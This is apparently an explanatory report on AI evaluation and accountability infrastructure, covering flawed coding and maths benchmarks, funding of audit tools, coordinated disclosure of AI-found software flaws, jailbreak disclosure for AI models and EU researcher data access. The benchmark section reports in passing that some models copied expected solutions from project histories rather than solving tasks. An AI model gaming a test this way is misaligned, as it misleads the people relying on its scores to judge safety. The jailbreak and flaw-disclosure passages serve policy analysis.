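Companies use benchmark results to decide whether a model is safe to release, so errors in a benchmark can affect that decision as well as the model's ranking. In 2026, three widely used benchmarks turned out to contain many errors.

| Benchmark | Who made it | Who checked it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (500 programming tasks) | OpenAI selected the tasks from an earlier benchmark | OpenAI | At least 59.4% of 138 audited tasks flawed |
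| SWE-bench Pro (731 public programming tasks) | Scale AI, a data company | OpenAI | About 30% of tasks broken |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | Epoch AI, a research non-profit | Epoch AI | Errors in 42% of problems |

In the two SWE-bench benchmarks, a model changes code to fix a real problem from an open-source project, and automated tests check the result. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* recounts that in 2024 the company had three experts review each of 1,699 problems, about 5,100 reviews in all, and kept 500 of the problems. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that many of the tests for those 500 still rejected correct solutions, including some that accepted only one of several reasonable fixes.

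The 59.4 percent figure covers only the tasks OpenAI audited, which were ones its o3 model had not consistently solved and were therefore more likely to be faulty. That is about 82 tasks, or 16 percent of the benchmark's 500 if the rest are sound. Even so, a model that solved every task could score well below 100 percent, and a model that had seen the expected solutions in training could do better than one that hadn't.

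OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation later in the year. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* shows that others had also adopted the test, including the Center itself for its public dashboard. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which publishes model rankings, had already dropped it. Some models had copied the solutions from the projects' stored histories instead of solving the tasks.

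OpenAI had an interest in these findings, because its models look better if the tasks they fail turn out to be broken. But it also had to admit that its own selection in 2024 had let many flaws through and that its replacement was little better. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole of SWE-bench Pro posted on the forum LessWrong, supports the general finding but reports a somewhat lower figure, with 15 to 24 percent of the tasks unsolvable. The two audits may have counted different kinds of flaws. According to the post, its author told the project about the problem but received no reply.

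Epoch published its corrections to FrontierMath in June 2026. Epoch had a reputation to protect as the benchmark's creator, and OpenAI had helped to pay for it, so neither was a disinterested judge. But finding so many errors in its own work embarrassed Epoch, which makes the result more credible. The errors found in these three benchmarks don't show that they are worse than others, which may not have been checked.

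The effect of broken tasks on a score can be written as

measured score = t × (1 − e) + m × e

where t is the share of sound tasks that the model solves, e is the share of tasks that are broken, and m is the share of broken tasks that it passes anyway. Suppose that 30 percent of the tasks are broken and the model solves 80 percent of the sound ones. If it passes none of the broken ones, it scores 56 percent. If it has memorised the expected solutions to half of them, it scores 71 percent, with no more real ability. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* warns that such flaws can distort the case for a model's safety. A score that is too low is the more dangerous error when a company is testing for a harmful ability, because the model may stay below the level at which the company would add safeguards.

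### Many tools for measuring, few for redress

Even a sound benchmark can't help people who don't know that software made a decision about them, or who know but can't get it changed. For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) collected 390 audit tools and interviewed 35 people who build or use them. They sorted the tools by the audit stage each one supports, and some tools support more than one stage.

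| Stage of the audit | Number of tools |
|---|---|
| Setting standards | 184 |
| Measuring performance | 116 |
| Discovering harms | 43 |
| Collecting data from outside | 42 |
| Advocacy, including legal help and organising | 13 |
| Access that the system's operator provides | 12 |
| Communicating results | 2 |

The largest group, tools for setting standards, includes 75 statements of principle or similar documents, and only 8 percent of the group includes any code or data. Upkeep was also a problem for data collection. A journalist who writes programs to gather data from websites told Ojewale and colleagues that the programs break all the time and take a huge amount of work to keep running.

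If an audit has to pass through every stage before anything changes, it is a weakest-link process, and another tool for measuring fairness adds little when nobody can get the data or act on the result. But the counts don't prove that the smaller groups need more software, since someone seeking redress may need a lawyer more than a program. The search was also mainly in English and ended in September 2023, before many of the current tools for testing AI agents existed.

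A newer count has not changed the picture much. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) describes a review of 435 tools in seven stages, apparently a later version of the same survey. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) finds that research still concentrates on detecting harm rather than on what follows. *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?* (2025) examined 50 projects for detecting or reducing bias and found that 53 percent became inactive within three years. Some may have been finished experiments that nobody needed any more, but a list of available tools will include many that nobody maintains.

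### Who pays, and who depends on them

Each way of paying for upkeep makes the tool depend on somebody different.

| Source of upkeep | Example | What the tool depends on |
|---|---|---|
| State funding | Inspect and Inspect Evals | One government's budget and priorities |
| Company sponsorship | Stability AI and Hugging Face at EleutherAI | Firms with an interest in how models score |
| Paid support | curl's support contracts | Customers, whose problems come first |
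| Volunteers | Contributors to Inspect | Spare time and savings |

State funding suits a public good because a government can tax people who would otherwise free ride. But the British government pays for tools used around the world, so other governments can free ride on it. The American agency CAISI, for example, based its version of one cyber-security test on code from Inspect Evals. When Britain's AISI reduced a contract, American officials faced slower repairs to a tool they used and had no say in the decision.

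Company sponsorship creates a conflict of interest because some sponsors make or distribute the models that the harness tests. The harness's code is public, so a sponsor would find it hard to rig the scoring unnoticed. A sponsor could more easily influence which benchmarks the maintainers add or repair first, though there is no evidence that any has. AI companies also affect the project by hiring its people. The Living Library's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* reports that EleutherAI employees have tripled or quadrupled their pay by moving to companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

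Paid support gives maintainers a steady income and a reason to answer quickly, but it also puts paying users ahead of others. Arcadia's contract works partly like this, even though the state is the customer. The team reserves some time for urgent requests from prominent users, who sometimes need an answer within a day, but a student who reports the same bug has no claim to that time.

A project run by volunteers has no funder to answer to, but the volunteers can stop at any time. In *3 months full-time contributing software to Inspect*, Duong describes planning two months of work on small grants and staying for seven. He wrote 56 accepted changes to Inspect and related packages, and had worked unpaid for five months when he asked for another $10,000. EleutherAI said in 2023 that most contributors could not keep doing advanced research on top of a forty-hour job.

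A tool with several funders depends less on any one of them, but the number of grants can be misleading because many may come from the same funder. Coefficient Giving, a large American foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, has paid for the volunteer programme at Inspect Evals and funded EleutherAI. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists $22.7 million from the same foundation in October 2026 alone. If the foundation stopped funding AI testing, all three organisations would have to look for money at the same time.

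Money is also unevenly spread across open source. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) compares two large organisations that support open-source software: the Linux Foundation, which took in $292 million in 2024, and the Apache Software Foundation, whose projects rely on volunteers and sponsors, which took in $2.4 million. Companies could jointly fund the upkeep of testing tools, as some now do for security fixes through Akrites. They would have to pay for dull work, such as answering bug reports and checking old answer keys, that rarely produces anything new to announce.

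## Disclosing flaws when knowledge of them can also do harm

Publishing a security flaw can hurt people the same day, because attackers read the announcements too, whereas publishing a benchmark spoils it as a test only gradually. Keeping a flaw secret also puts users at risk, since they can't protect themselves from a danger they haven't heard of. Software developers and security researchers deal with this through a routine called coordinated disclosure. AI tools now find flaws faster than the people who follow this routine can fix them, and AI models also have flaws that the routine doesn't fit.

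### From private report to publication

Coordinated disclosure normally has five steps.

1. Whoever finds the flaw reports it privately to the people who maintain the software.
2. The maintainers confirm that it is real and decide how serious it is.
3. Both sides keep it secret for an agreed period, the embargo.
4. The maintainers write and test a fix, then release it.
5. They publish an advisory that tells users what was wrong. The full technical details often follow some weeks later, when more users have installed the fix.

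An embargo needs a deadline, because without one a company could leave the flaw unfixed for years. The usual limit is 90 days. For flaws Anthropic reports from January 2027, its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets shorter deadlines of 30 days for high- or critical-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest. If attackers are already using a flaw, the target is seven days. If the maintainers don't reply within 15 days, Anthropic tries to bring in an outside coordinator. After a fix comes out, it generally waits another 30 days before publishing the full details.

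### Who knows, and when

A description of a flaw resembles a non-rival good, in that people can share it and still have it, but its value to defenders depends on who else has it. If attackers get the description before users have the fix, the maintainers still have the same text but can protect far fewer people with it. Once users have installed the fix, the published description becomes an ordinary public good that other programmers can learn from.

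A small model shows when secrecy is worth its cost. Suppose that a fix will take T days. If the finder publishes immediately, attackers know about the flaw on all T days, but users can switch off the affected feature or watch for attacks, so only a share k of the harm remains. If the finder keeps quiet, nothing happens until an attacker finds the flaw independently, which has a probability r each day. From then on, users suffer the full harm, H per day, because they have had no warning. The expected number of days on which attackers hold the secret is

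D = T − [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + … + (1 − r)^T]

On the other T − D days, secrecy prevents the k × H × (T − D) of harm that publication would have caused. On the D days, users suffer (1 − k) × H × D of harm that a warning would have prevented. The table uses a 30-day embargo and assumes that a warning halves the harm (k = 0.5). It measures harm in days of full harm, so H = 1.

| | r = 1% a day | r = 20% a day |
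|---|---|---|
| Chance that an attacker finds the flaw within 30 days | 26% | 99.9% |
| Expected days on which attackers hold the secret (D) | 4.2 | 26.0 |
| Harm prevented by secrecy | 12.9 | 2.0 |
| Harm from leaving users unwarned | 2.1 | 13.0 |
| Net benefit of secrecy | +10.8 | −11.0 |

The two options break even when the daily chance of rediscovery is about 5 percent. The finder could also end the embargo early. Another day of secrecy helps only while the chance that attackers already have the flaw is below k, which holds for 68 days at a daily chance of 1 percent but only three days at 20 percent. If AI has made rediscovery more likely, that is a reason to shorten the traditional 90-day embargo, as Anthropic is doing.

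H multiplies both sides, so in this model the severity of a flaw doesn't determine whether disclosure is better than secrecy. The answer depends more on what users can do with a warning. The owner of a television that contains curl can do almost nothing until the manufacturer sends an update. If a warning prevents only a tenth of the harm (k = 0.9), secrecy is slightly better even at 20 percent a day.

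The model treats everyone who rediscovers the flaw as an attacker, although many are researchers who will report it. It also assumes that publication doesn't speed up the fix, and it leaves out the hours maintainers spend handling secret reports.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 because it thought its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release to the public. About 50 organisations that build or maintain important software got access first, so they could repair their code before attackers had equally good tools. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more would join if they met its requirements. Access was therefore a club good, although the repairs also protect the members' customers.

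Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that the project's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it found in an earlier version with an older Anthropic model. Outsiders can't check most of the partners' figures, because the details remain secret until users have the fixes.

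Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and publishes running totals for them. The table combines the May figures, some of which appear in a post on the Openwall mailing list, with the November figures from Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
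| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Fixes that Anthropic knows of | 97 | 629 |

Between these dates, the number of reported flaws grew by about 21 a day and the number of known fixes by about three. Reported flaws without a known fix roughly tripled, from about 1,500 to 4,458. In May, Anthropic said that many reports were too recent for a fix and that it had probably missed some fixes released without an advisory. Missed fixes may still be an explanation in November, but the flaws it reported in the spring are no longer recent.

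The work also piles up before it reaches the maintainers. Six outside security firms check the models' findings for Anthropic, and by November they had reviewed 6,376 of them, or 17 percent. They confirmed 94 percent of those as real but had sent maintainers only 1,862 reports. Anthropic sent another 3,225 without the firms' check, in some cases because maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. Other maintainers asked it to slow down. The overload extends beyond curl and Linux. OpenSSL's team told Infosecurity Magazine in August that its security inbox had gone from about nine messages a month to roughly 70.

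In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on security flaws, found 421 fixes on the dashboard but only 202 in Anthropic's list of individual findings. Of the flaws that both Anthropic's model and the maintainers had rated, the model rated 91.5 percent as high or critical and the maintainers 51.3 percent. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), in November the company lowered its count of reported flaws, mainly because many duplicated its other findings. The totals are therefore best read as rough measures of a growing backlog.

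For each flaw on the list, Anthropic compromises between secrecy and openness by publishing a hash, a short code computed from the flaw's description. Nobody can work out the description from the code, so publishing it doesn't show attackers where to look. When Anthropic later publishes the description, anyone can recompute the code and check that it matches, which proves that Anthropic hasn't rewritten the finding since it published the code.

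### The five "confirmed" flaws in curl

The curl project was supposed to get access to Mythos through the Linux Foundation. Weeks passed without it, so Stenberg accepted when someone who already had access offered to scan curl's 178,000 lines of code. The report arrived on 6 May and listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". After spending some hours on them, the security team concluded that one was a flaw of low severity, one was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already described (Stenberg, 2026, *curl up 2026 summary*).

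One out of five is far below the 94 percent that the outside firms confirmed. Five findings are too few to measure a rate, and the two figures also count different things. The firms count a finding as valid if the bug is real, even if the maintainers will probably never fix it because it lies outside what the software promises. The curl team considers whether the finding puts users in danger. Documented behaviour can pass the firms' test and fail curl's, which may explain part of the gap.

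Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been mostly marketing. Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, and he saw no sign that Mythos was much better. He acknowledged that those tools had removed the easy bugs first and that Mythos might do better elsewhere. The report also described about twenty other bugs, with hardly any false alarms.

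Mozilla's experience suggests the opposite, and the difference matters for the embargo as well as for Anthropic's reputation, because Glasswing gives defenders a head start only if attackers can't find the same flaws with the tools they already have. If Mythos finds flaws that other models miss, r is low until somebody releases a model as good, but if Stenberg is right, r was never very low. Garrity found that maintainers had already fixed 18 of the flaws on Anthropic's list before Anthropic reported them, so other people had found at least some of these flaws, or had removed them by chance.

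### When everybody finds the same flaw

Linux maintainers have largely given up on embargoes for flaws that people find with ordinary AI tools. Reports to their private security list rose from two or three a week two years ago to between five and ten a day by March 2026, and many were duplicates, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux*.

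Torvalds argued in May that a bug found with more or less standard AI tools "pretty much by definition IS NOT SECRET", so keeping it on a private list makes it harder to fix and doesn't hide it from anyone who matters. Greg Kroah-Hartman agreed, but wanted to keep working demonstrations of a flaw off the public lists.

Willy Tarreau, another longtime kernel maintainer, thought Torvalds was 99.9 percent right. Tarreau (2026), in *Documentation*, wrote that up to three reports of the same flaw had arrived within two days. But he wanted an exception for someone whose own skill had guided the tool to a flaw that others would miss. He admitted he didn't know how to word it, since most reporters believe they have done something exceptional. He then proposed sending reports of AI-found flaws to the maintainers and a public list, sending the demonstration to the maintainers alone, and keeping other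 security reports private. Under the kernel's documentation, people should now treat AI-found flaws as public.

Three reports in two days suggest a rediscovery rate well above 20 percent a day for that flaw. The average is probably much lower, because maintainers remember the flaws reported three times rather than those reported once. The reporters were also trying to help, but an attacker could run the same tools on the same code, so Tarreau had reason to tell Elektroniktidningen that embargoes were pointless for such flaws. His argument is weaker for a flaw that only a restricted model can find. It is also weaker where publication lets attackers skip the difficult work of figuring out how to exploit a flaw, which is why the Linux maintainers hold back the demonstrations. The curl team instead keeps only serious flaws private.

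### Sharing flaws before publication

Even when flaws must stay secret for a while, defenders can share them with each other to avoid duplicating work. Chainguard, a software-security company, runs a coalition called Athena in which members pool the flaws they find. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Chainguard repairs the affected software privately and gives members the repaired versions before disclosure. Until the public fix arrives, that protection is a club good, and everyone else runs the faulty version while all the members' security teams may know about the flaw.

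Buchanan's question about the right size of a club applies here, with leaks in place of crowding. If each member has a chance ℓ of leaking a given flaw, the chance that at least one of n members does so is

1 − (1 − ℓ)^n

If each member's chance of leaking a flaw, ℓ, is one in a thousand (an invented figure), the chance that at least one member leaks it is 2.5 percent with 25 members and 18 percent with 200. A new member contributes findings and protects its own customers, but it also makes a leak more likely, which puts everyone still waiting for the fix at greater risk.

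The US government has set up a larger exchange called Gold Eagle. An executive order of 2 June 2026 directed the Treasury, working with other agencies including the National Security Agency (NSA), to form a clearinghouse for flaws "in voluntary collaboration with the AI industry" (quoted in Mayer Brown, 2026). The White House (2026) announced in July that Gold Eagle had begun to collect and prioritise reports. It is meant to reduce duplicate scanning and to tell government and private defenders which flaws to fix first.

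A clearinghouse that receives most reports could merge duplicates before they take up maintainers' time. But a company that submits a flaw gives up control of a secret, while much of the benefit goes to others, so each company has some reason to wait for others to submit first. Two weeks after the launch, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), the government had not yet explained how companies could take part, how it would keep submissions confidential or how it would set priorities. GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* says Gold Eagle's success depends on whether industry trusts it enough to share. The NSA's role may not help build that trust, since the agency also breaks into foreign computer systems and can use unfixed flaws to do so. A central list of unfixed flaws would be an obvious target for spies.

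### Flaws in AI models

Everything so far concerns flaws that AI finds in ordinary software. AI models also have flaws, such as a tendency to give dangerous medical advice, to repeat private data from their training or to comply with requests that their developers trained them to refuse. An input that gets a model to comply with such a request is called a jailbreak. Three features make flaws in AI models hard to handle by the usual steps.

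One flaw may affect many companies. Developers train their models on similar data with similar methods, so a jailbreak for one model often works on others, and many products run on the same few models. Reporting a flaw to only one company leaves the rest exposed, and that company's public fix may alert people who will try the same attack on other companies' systems.

A flaw in an AI model often has no complete fix. The curl team can change a few lines of code and test whether the flaw is gone. But a model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that training adjusts together, so retraining it to avoid one bad answer may leave similar ones in place or make it refuse harmless requests. A filter usually makes the failure rarer without removing it. An embargo that waits for a complete fix might therefore never end. Even if an attacker had only a 1 percent chance of finding the flaw each day,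 the chance of it being found within a year would be 97 percent.

Finally, it may be unclear who should receive the report. Suppose a small company builds a medical chatbot by adjusting a large developer's model with data from another supplier. A doctor who notices dangerous advice could reasonably write to any of the three. If the developer has released the model for anyone to download, it can publish a better version but can't change the copies people already have. A company's security team may also reject the report because nobody has broken into a system.

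### Forms, legal protection and a shared address

Sven Cattell, Avijit Ghosh and Lucie-Aimée Kaffee proposed a version of coordinated disclosure for such problems in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024). The developer states in an extended model card what the model is for and how it should behave. A reporter can then show that the model departs from this documentation, much as the curl team used its own documentation to reject three of the five Mythos findings. The definition of a flaw can expand as reports come in, since no developer can foresee every problem. An independent panel settles disputes between reporter and developer, and automated checks help verify claims.

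The organisers of a contest at the DEF CON hacker conference tried a similar process in August 2024. *To Err is AI* (2024), by Sean McGregor and colleagues, describes how 495 people tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. A panel from the model's own safety programme judged the reports and paid participants who showed that the documentation needed to change. This was a sensible test of whether people can report such flaws in an orderly way, but changing the documentation doesn't fix the model.

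Shayne Longpre, Kevin Klyman and colleagues made three broader proposals in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They want a standard report form, so that recipients can reproduce the problem and judge its importance without a long correspondence. They want developers to accept reports on all flaws, not only security flaws, and to promise legal protection to people who test in good faith. They also want a shared centre that passes each report to all the companies it may concern.

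The form shifts work from the reviewer to the reporter, which helps when reviewers have little time. But AI tools can also fill in forms, and curl's experience suggests that inviting more reports may still create more work than a small team can do, even if the reports are well written. A shared centre would spare reviewers some duplicate reports and reporters some letters, but as with Athena and Gold Eagle, every additional recipient could leak the flaw. A leak could do damage for longer if the AI flaw has no patch.

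Many companies' terms forbid the kind of testing that reveals flaws, so a researcher may lose an account or face a lawsuit for doing work that benefits other users. Because the researcher bears that risk alone while the benefit is a public good, one would expect too little testing. A company can reduce the risk by promising legal protection, often called a safe harbour. Since a criminal could claim to be a researcher, the protection usually depends on conduct and covers only someone who avoids other users' data, causes no damage and reports the flaw promptly. The company's promise doesn't bind prosecutors or other companies, so it removes only part of the risk.

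Companies have adopted some of this. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each offered up to $25,000 for jailbreaks that worked across a range of dangerous questions, but both selected the testers, and OpenAI required them to keep their findings confidential. In January 2026, HackerOne published a standard safe-harbour text that its customers can adopt for AI research. In March, OpenAI launched a bounty for safety problems that don't qualify as security flaws, though it excluded ordinary jailbreaks.

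The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI offers stronger protection to some testers. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators who follow certain rules, and not to delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days except in unusual cases. The promise is part of a scheme in which the company gives evaluators access, so it may not help a customer who finds a flaw by accident.

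The shared centre has made the least progress. AI companies exchange some threat information, but an outside tester who finds a flaw in five companies' models generally still has to report it to each one separately, under that company's rules.

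## Europe's vetted-researcher scheme and other gated access

Anyone with an account can test a chatbot for flaws, but a researcher who wants to know which videos TikTok recommended to teenagers last month needs records that only TikTok has. Europe's public moderation database doesn't contain them. Article 40 of the DSA therefore gives researchers a right to data from the largest platforms and search engines, those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. For internal data, the law relies on vetted access, which means an authority or company must first approve the people who will see it.

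### Two routes to a platform's data

| | Open route, Article 40(12) | Vetted route, Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Material that anyone can see on the platform, such as public posts | Internal records, such as which posts individual users saw |
| Who qualifies | Researchers without commercial interests, including those at non-profit organisations | The same, if they also belong to a research organisation |
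| Who decides | The platform | The regulator of the country where the platform has its EU base |
| In use since | 2023 | October 2025 |

The open route is useful even though the data is public, because it lets researchers collect posts automatically instead of reading them one at a time. On both routes, applicants must disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data and ask only for what they need. They must study a "systemic risk", a category that includes illegal content and harm to elections, minors or fundamental rights (European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, *FAQs*, 2025). Vetted researchers must also promise to publish their results free of charge.

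Journalists and independent researchers usually have only the open route. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, says in its guidance *Article 40 DSA* that a civil-society group may count as a research organisation if it does scientific research for a public-interest mission.

No one could use the vetted route until the European Commission set more detailed rules in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which took effect on 29 October 2025. The regulator has 80 working days, or nearly four months, to decide on an application, and must give reasons if it needs longer. Platforms must publish catalogues of their internal data, because researchers can't easily request data they don't know exists. The regulation's examples include users' viewing histories, tests of new features and logs of changes to moderation software. The regulator also decides whether researchers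 can download the data or must use a secure processing environment, a closed computer system where they can analyse the data but not take it away.

A platform has 15 days to object, and it can argue only that it doesn't have the data or that access would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. Commercial considerations may justify stricter conditions but not an automatic refusal. If the regulator rejects the objection, the platform can ask for mediation at its own expense, though the regulator doesn't have to take part.

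### How one application failed

Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi describe their attempt to use the vetted route in a blog post, *If at first you don't succeed*. Their team of two computer scientists and a legal scholar from two Dutch universities wanted to study paid political content on TikTok around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for public posts that TikTok's research interface did not reliably supply, and for internal material, including reports of rule-breaking posts and the guidelines that TikTok's staff use to enforce its rules.

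The researchers applied to the Dutch regulator on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. TikTok has its EU base in Ireland, so the Dutch regulator could give only a non-binding opinion, and the decision belonged to the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. It refused the application on 19 February 2026, around the 80-day deadline.

The application failed on five of seven criteria. The team had not proved that its members qualified as vetted researchers, that they were independent of commercial interests, or that they could keep the data secure and confidential. It also had not justified the data and time frames it asked for, or explained what it would publish and how that would protect personal data.

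The first failure was mostly about language. All three worked full-time at universities, but their proof was not in an official language of the authority deciding the case. Coimisiún na Meán's page *Vetted Researcher Data Access* specifies English or Irish. The regulator's detailed guidance for applicants came too late to help them. MLex's *Irish regulator clarifies application process for DSA researcher data access* (2026) reported its publication the day after the refusal.

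If the regulator had approved the application, it would have sent TikTok a formal request with dates and conditions for access. TikTok could then have objected and asked for mediation. The time limits for the regulator's decision and for mediation add up to 145 working days, or about seven months, not counting the time for the objection. The regulator would also have monitored the team's use of the data and could have ended its access. Under the current text of Ireland's *Broadcasting Act 2009*, published by the Law Reform Commission, refused applicants have only 14 days to ask for a review.

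Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves. They had prepared the application like a bid for research funding, when they were asking an authority to issue a legal order that a company might challenge in court. They now advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers, data-protection officer and security staff from the start. One early application can't show how strict the regulator usually is. But two members of the team had taken part in a pilot project on how Article 40 should work, so a less experienced team would probably have done no better.

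### Few applications and slow decisions

Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, had expected many applications. For its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025), it questioned 116 researchers between March and May 2025. Of these, 103 planned to apply within a year, and they expected to submit 602 applications in total, 448 of them in the first six months. The total is high partly because a study of five platforms needs five applications. The regulator recruited respondents through research networks and asked them to pass the survey on, so they were probably keener to apply than most researchers.

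By 19 May 2026, nearly seven months after the portal opened, regulators across the EU had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). That is about a ninth of the number that the survey respondents alone had planned for the first six months. A Commission official said at the time that no researcher had yet obtained access, though he thought the process was improving, according to Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026).

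By mid-September, regulators had still not approved any application on the vetted route, according to a conference talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social-science institute. She also described the platforms' data catalogues as superficial, which makes it harder to write the precise requests that regulators want. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) includes notes on her talk.

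Forty-nine applications in 29 weeks is fewer than two a week across all the national regulators. curl's seven volunteers and employees have received more security reports than that in a day, so volume can't be the main cause of the delay. Each application takes a long time, and the law firm Matheson, which advises companies on the process, lists some of the reasons in *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*. The regulator has to judge a platform's claims about confidentiality and security, decide whether the research would really help people understand a systemic risk, and apply data-protection and copyright law as well as the DSA. Weller adds that regulators go through several rounds of questions with applicants.

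The throughput condition from the first section shows how this could get worse. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an application takes 100 hours to assess and a reviewer works 800 hours in six months. Six reviewers could then handle 48 applications in that time. The survey respondents had planned 317 applications in that period for platforms based in Ireland, so one national office would have needed about 40 reviewers.

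Ireland is responsible for most of the large platforms, including the seven that interested the survey respondents most. Coimisiún na Meán therefore encourages researchers elsewhere in the EU to apply through their own country's regulator. This divides the initial checks among more people, but Ireland still makes the final assessment, so a shortage of reviewers there would delay research across Europe.

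France has a much busier system, in which a committee on statistical confidentiality handles almost 750 requests a year for access to government data, according to Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS : l'Europe force l'ouverture des données, leur exploitation reste verrouillée*. The committee's task is easier, since researchers choose from 579 known sources and no company is likely to dispute the request. But the French system suggests that careful vetting doesn't have to be this slow once the data is well described and the reviewers have seen similar requests. The committee is now considering broader permissions, with continuing checks on how researchers use the data.

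### Fines and court orders over public data

The Commission can fine a platform for withholding data on either route, but its known cases concern the open route. On the internal-data route, a platform has no request to refuse until regulators approve one.

In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million for obstructing researchers (Stravato Emes, 2026, *Why Better Platform Data Won't Show Regulators What They Need to See*). X had accepted only 4.7 percent of researchers' requests. Even the access it offered was equivalent to a commercial service that anyone could buy for $5,000 or more a month (Marsh and Seiling, 2026, *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*). X had 90 working days to correct this (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026) and has challenged the decision in court.

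The Commission's reasoning also sets limits for other platforms. An article on the German news site Netzpolitik, *Digital Services Act*, reports that the Commission considers more than two months an undue delay. The Commission also rejected attempts to make access depend on payment, institutional affiliation or a location in the EU. Researchers who meet the legal conditions don't need permission to scrape public pages (copy them automatically), and platforms can't impose a general ban on their doing so. The two-month limit is stricter than the 80 working days that regulators get on the vetted route, but that route covers internal data, which is more sensitive.

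Researchers have also enforced the open route themselves. On 17 February 2026, a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit, free access to public data until the end of June for research on the Hungarian election. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) explains that the organisation had lost a similar case about a German election because the court thought it had waited too long to sue. Researchers can make little use of a right to election data unless they can enforce it quickly.

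The Commission also accepted binding commitments from AliExpress on researcher access in June 2025. In October 2025, it issued preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). By early December 2026, it had made 20 preliminary findings of all kinds under the DSA but fined only three companies, according to *Soziale Medien* in the German regional newspaper inSüdthüringen. The Commission tells critics who find it too hesitant that its decisions have to survive in court.

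### Why anyone would fence off this data

Restricting access to a platform's records turns non-rival data into a club good and prevents useful research that would cost little extra once the data is ready, so it needs a justification. The strongest is privacy, because the records can show who knows whom and what each person watched. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, an academic's app collected information on tens of millions of Facebook users, and a political consultancy obtained it. Those users had no say in who got access to their data, so somebody had to protect their interests.

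Security and trade secrets are further reasons for restricting access. Someone who knows in detail how a moderation system works can write posts that get past it, and a competitor could learn from a platform's product tests. Each additional team with a copy also makes a leak more likely, as with the shared lists of software flaws. A secure processing environment reduces this risk but is less convenient. Victor Alamercery, who works on the DSA at the Commission, told a meeting in Paris in November 2026 that data security and usability were in tension.

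Vetting researchers may even have helped the right of access survive in court. Amazon argued that the DSA's rules for very large platforms violated its fundamental rights, including its right to privacy. The EU's General Court accepted that researcher access interferes with that right but found it proportionate, partly because the law controls which researchers can get the data. Amazon has appealed (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). If the higher court upholds the ruling, platforms will find it harder to argue that the law gives outsiders too much access.

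Goanta and Iamnitchi also defend strict safeguards, despite having been rejected themselves. They write that, as citizens, they would be disappointed if researchers could get such sensitive data without strict safeguards.

### Who gets through the gate

The case against gating is that it may select researchers for qualities, most clearly money, that have little to do with the value of their research. In the Irish survey, 58 percent of respondents named secure funding as a barrier, and a third named a lack of infrastructure or legal resources. Only 39 percent had access to a secure processing environment. The application is free, but it takes time from a university's lawyers, security staff and data-protection officer. A large university can spread that work over many projects, while a small organisation may need outside lawyers for its only application. At the Paris meeting, a member of France's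 data-protection authority warned that the best-funded teams might get most of the benefit from Europe's new system for sharing health data, which raises similar problems.

Even well-funded researchers need an institutional affiliation to use the vetted route. A journalist who has investigated TikTok for years must join a suitable organisation to use it, while a university scholar new to the subject can use it already. The rule is easy to check, and a research organisation can take responsibility for a data breach in a way that a single person can't. But the rule treats affiliation as a proxy for competence and care.

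It is harder to tell whether gating favours uncritical researchers. When the platform decides, it can reject a project because it expects bad publicity. X's refusal rate of about 95 percent left plenty of room for this, but it doesn't prove that X favoured uncritical researchers. On the vetted route, the regulator decides, and applicants have to be independent of commercial interests. The reasons Goanta and Iamnitchi received concerned their paperwork, not their criticism of TikTok. Some critics may still not apply, since 43 percent of the survey respondents were worried about legal, personal or safety repercussions of studying platforms.

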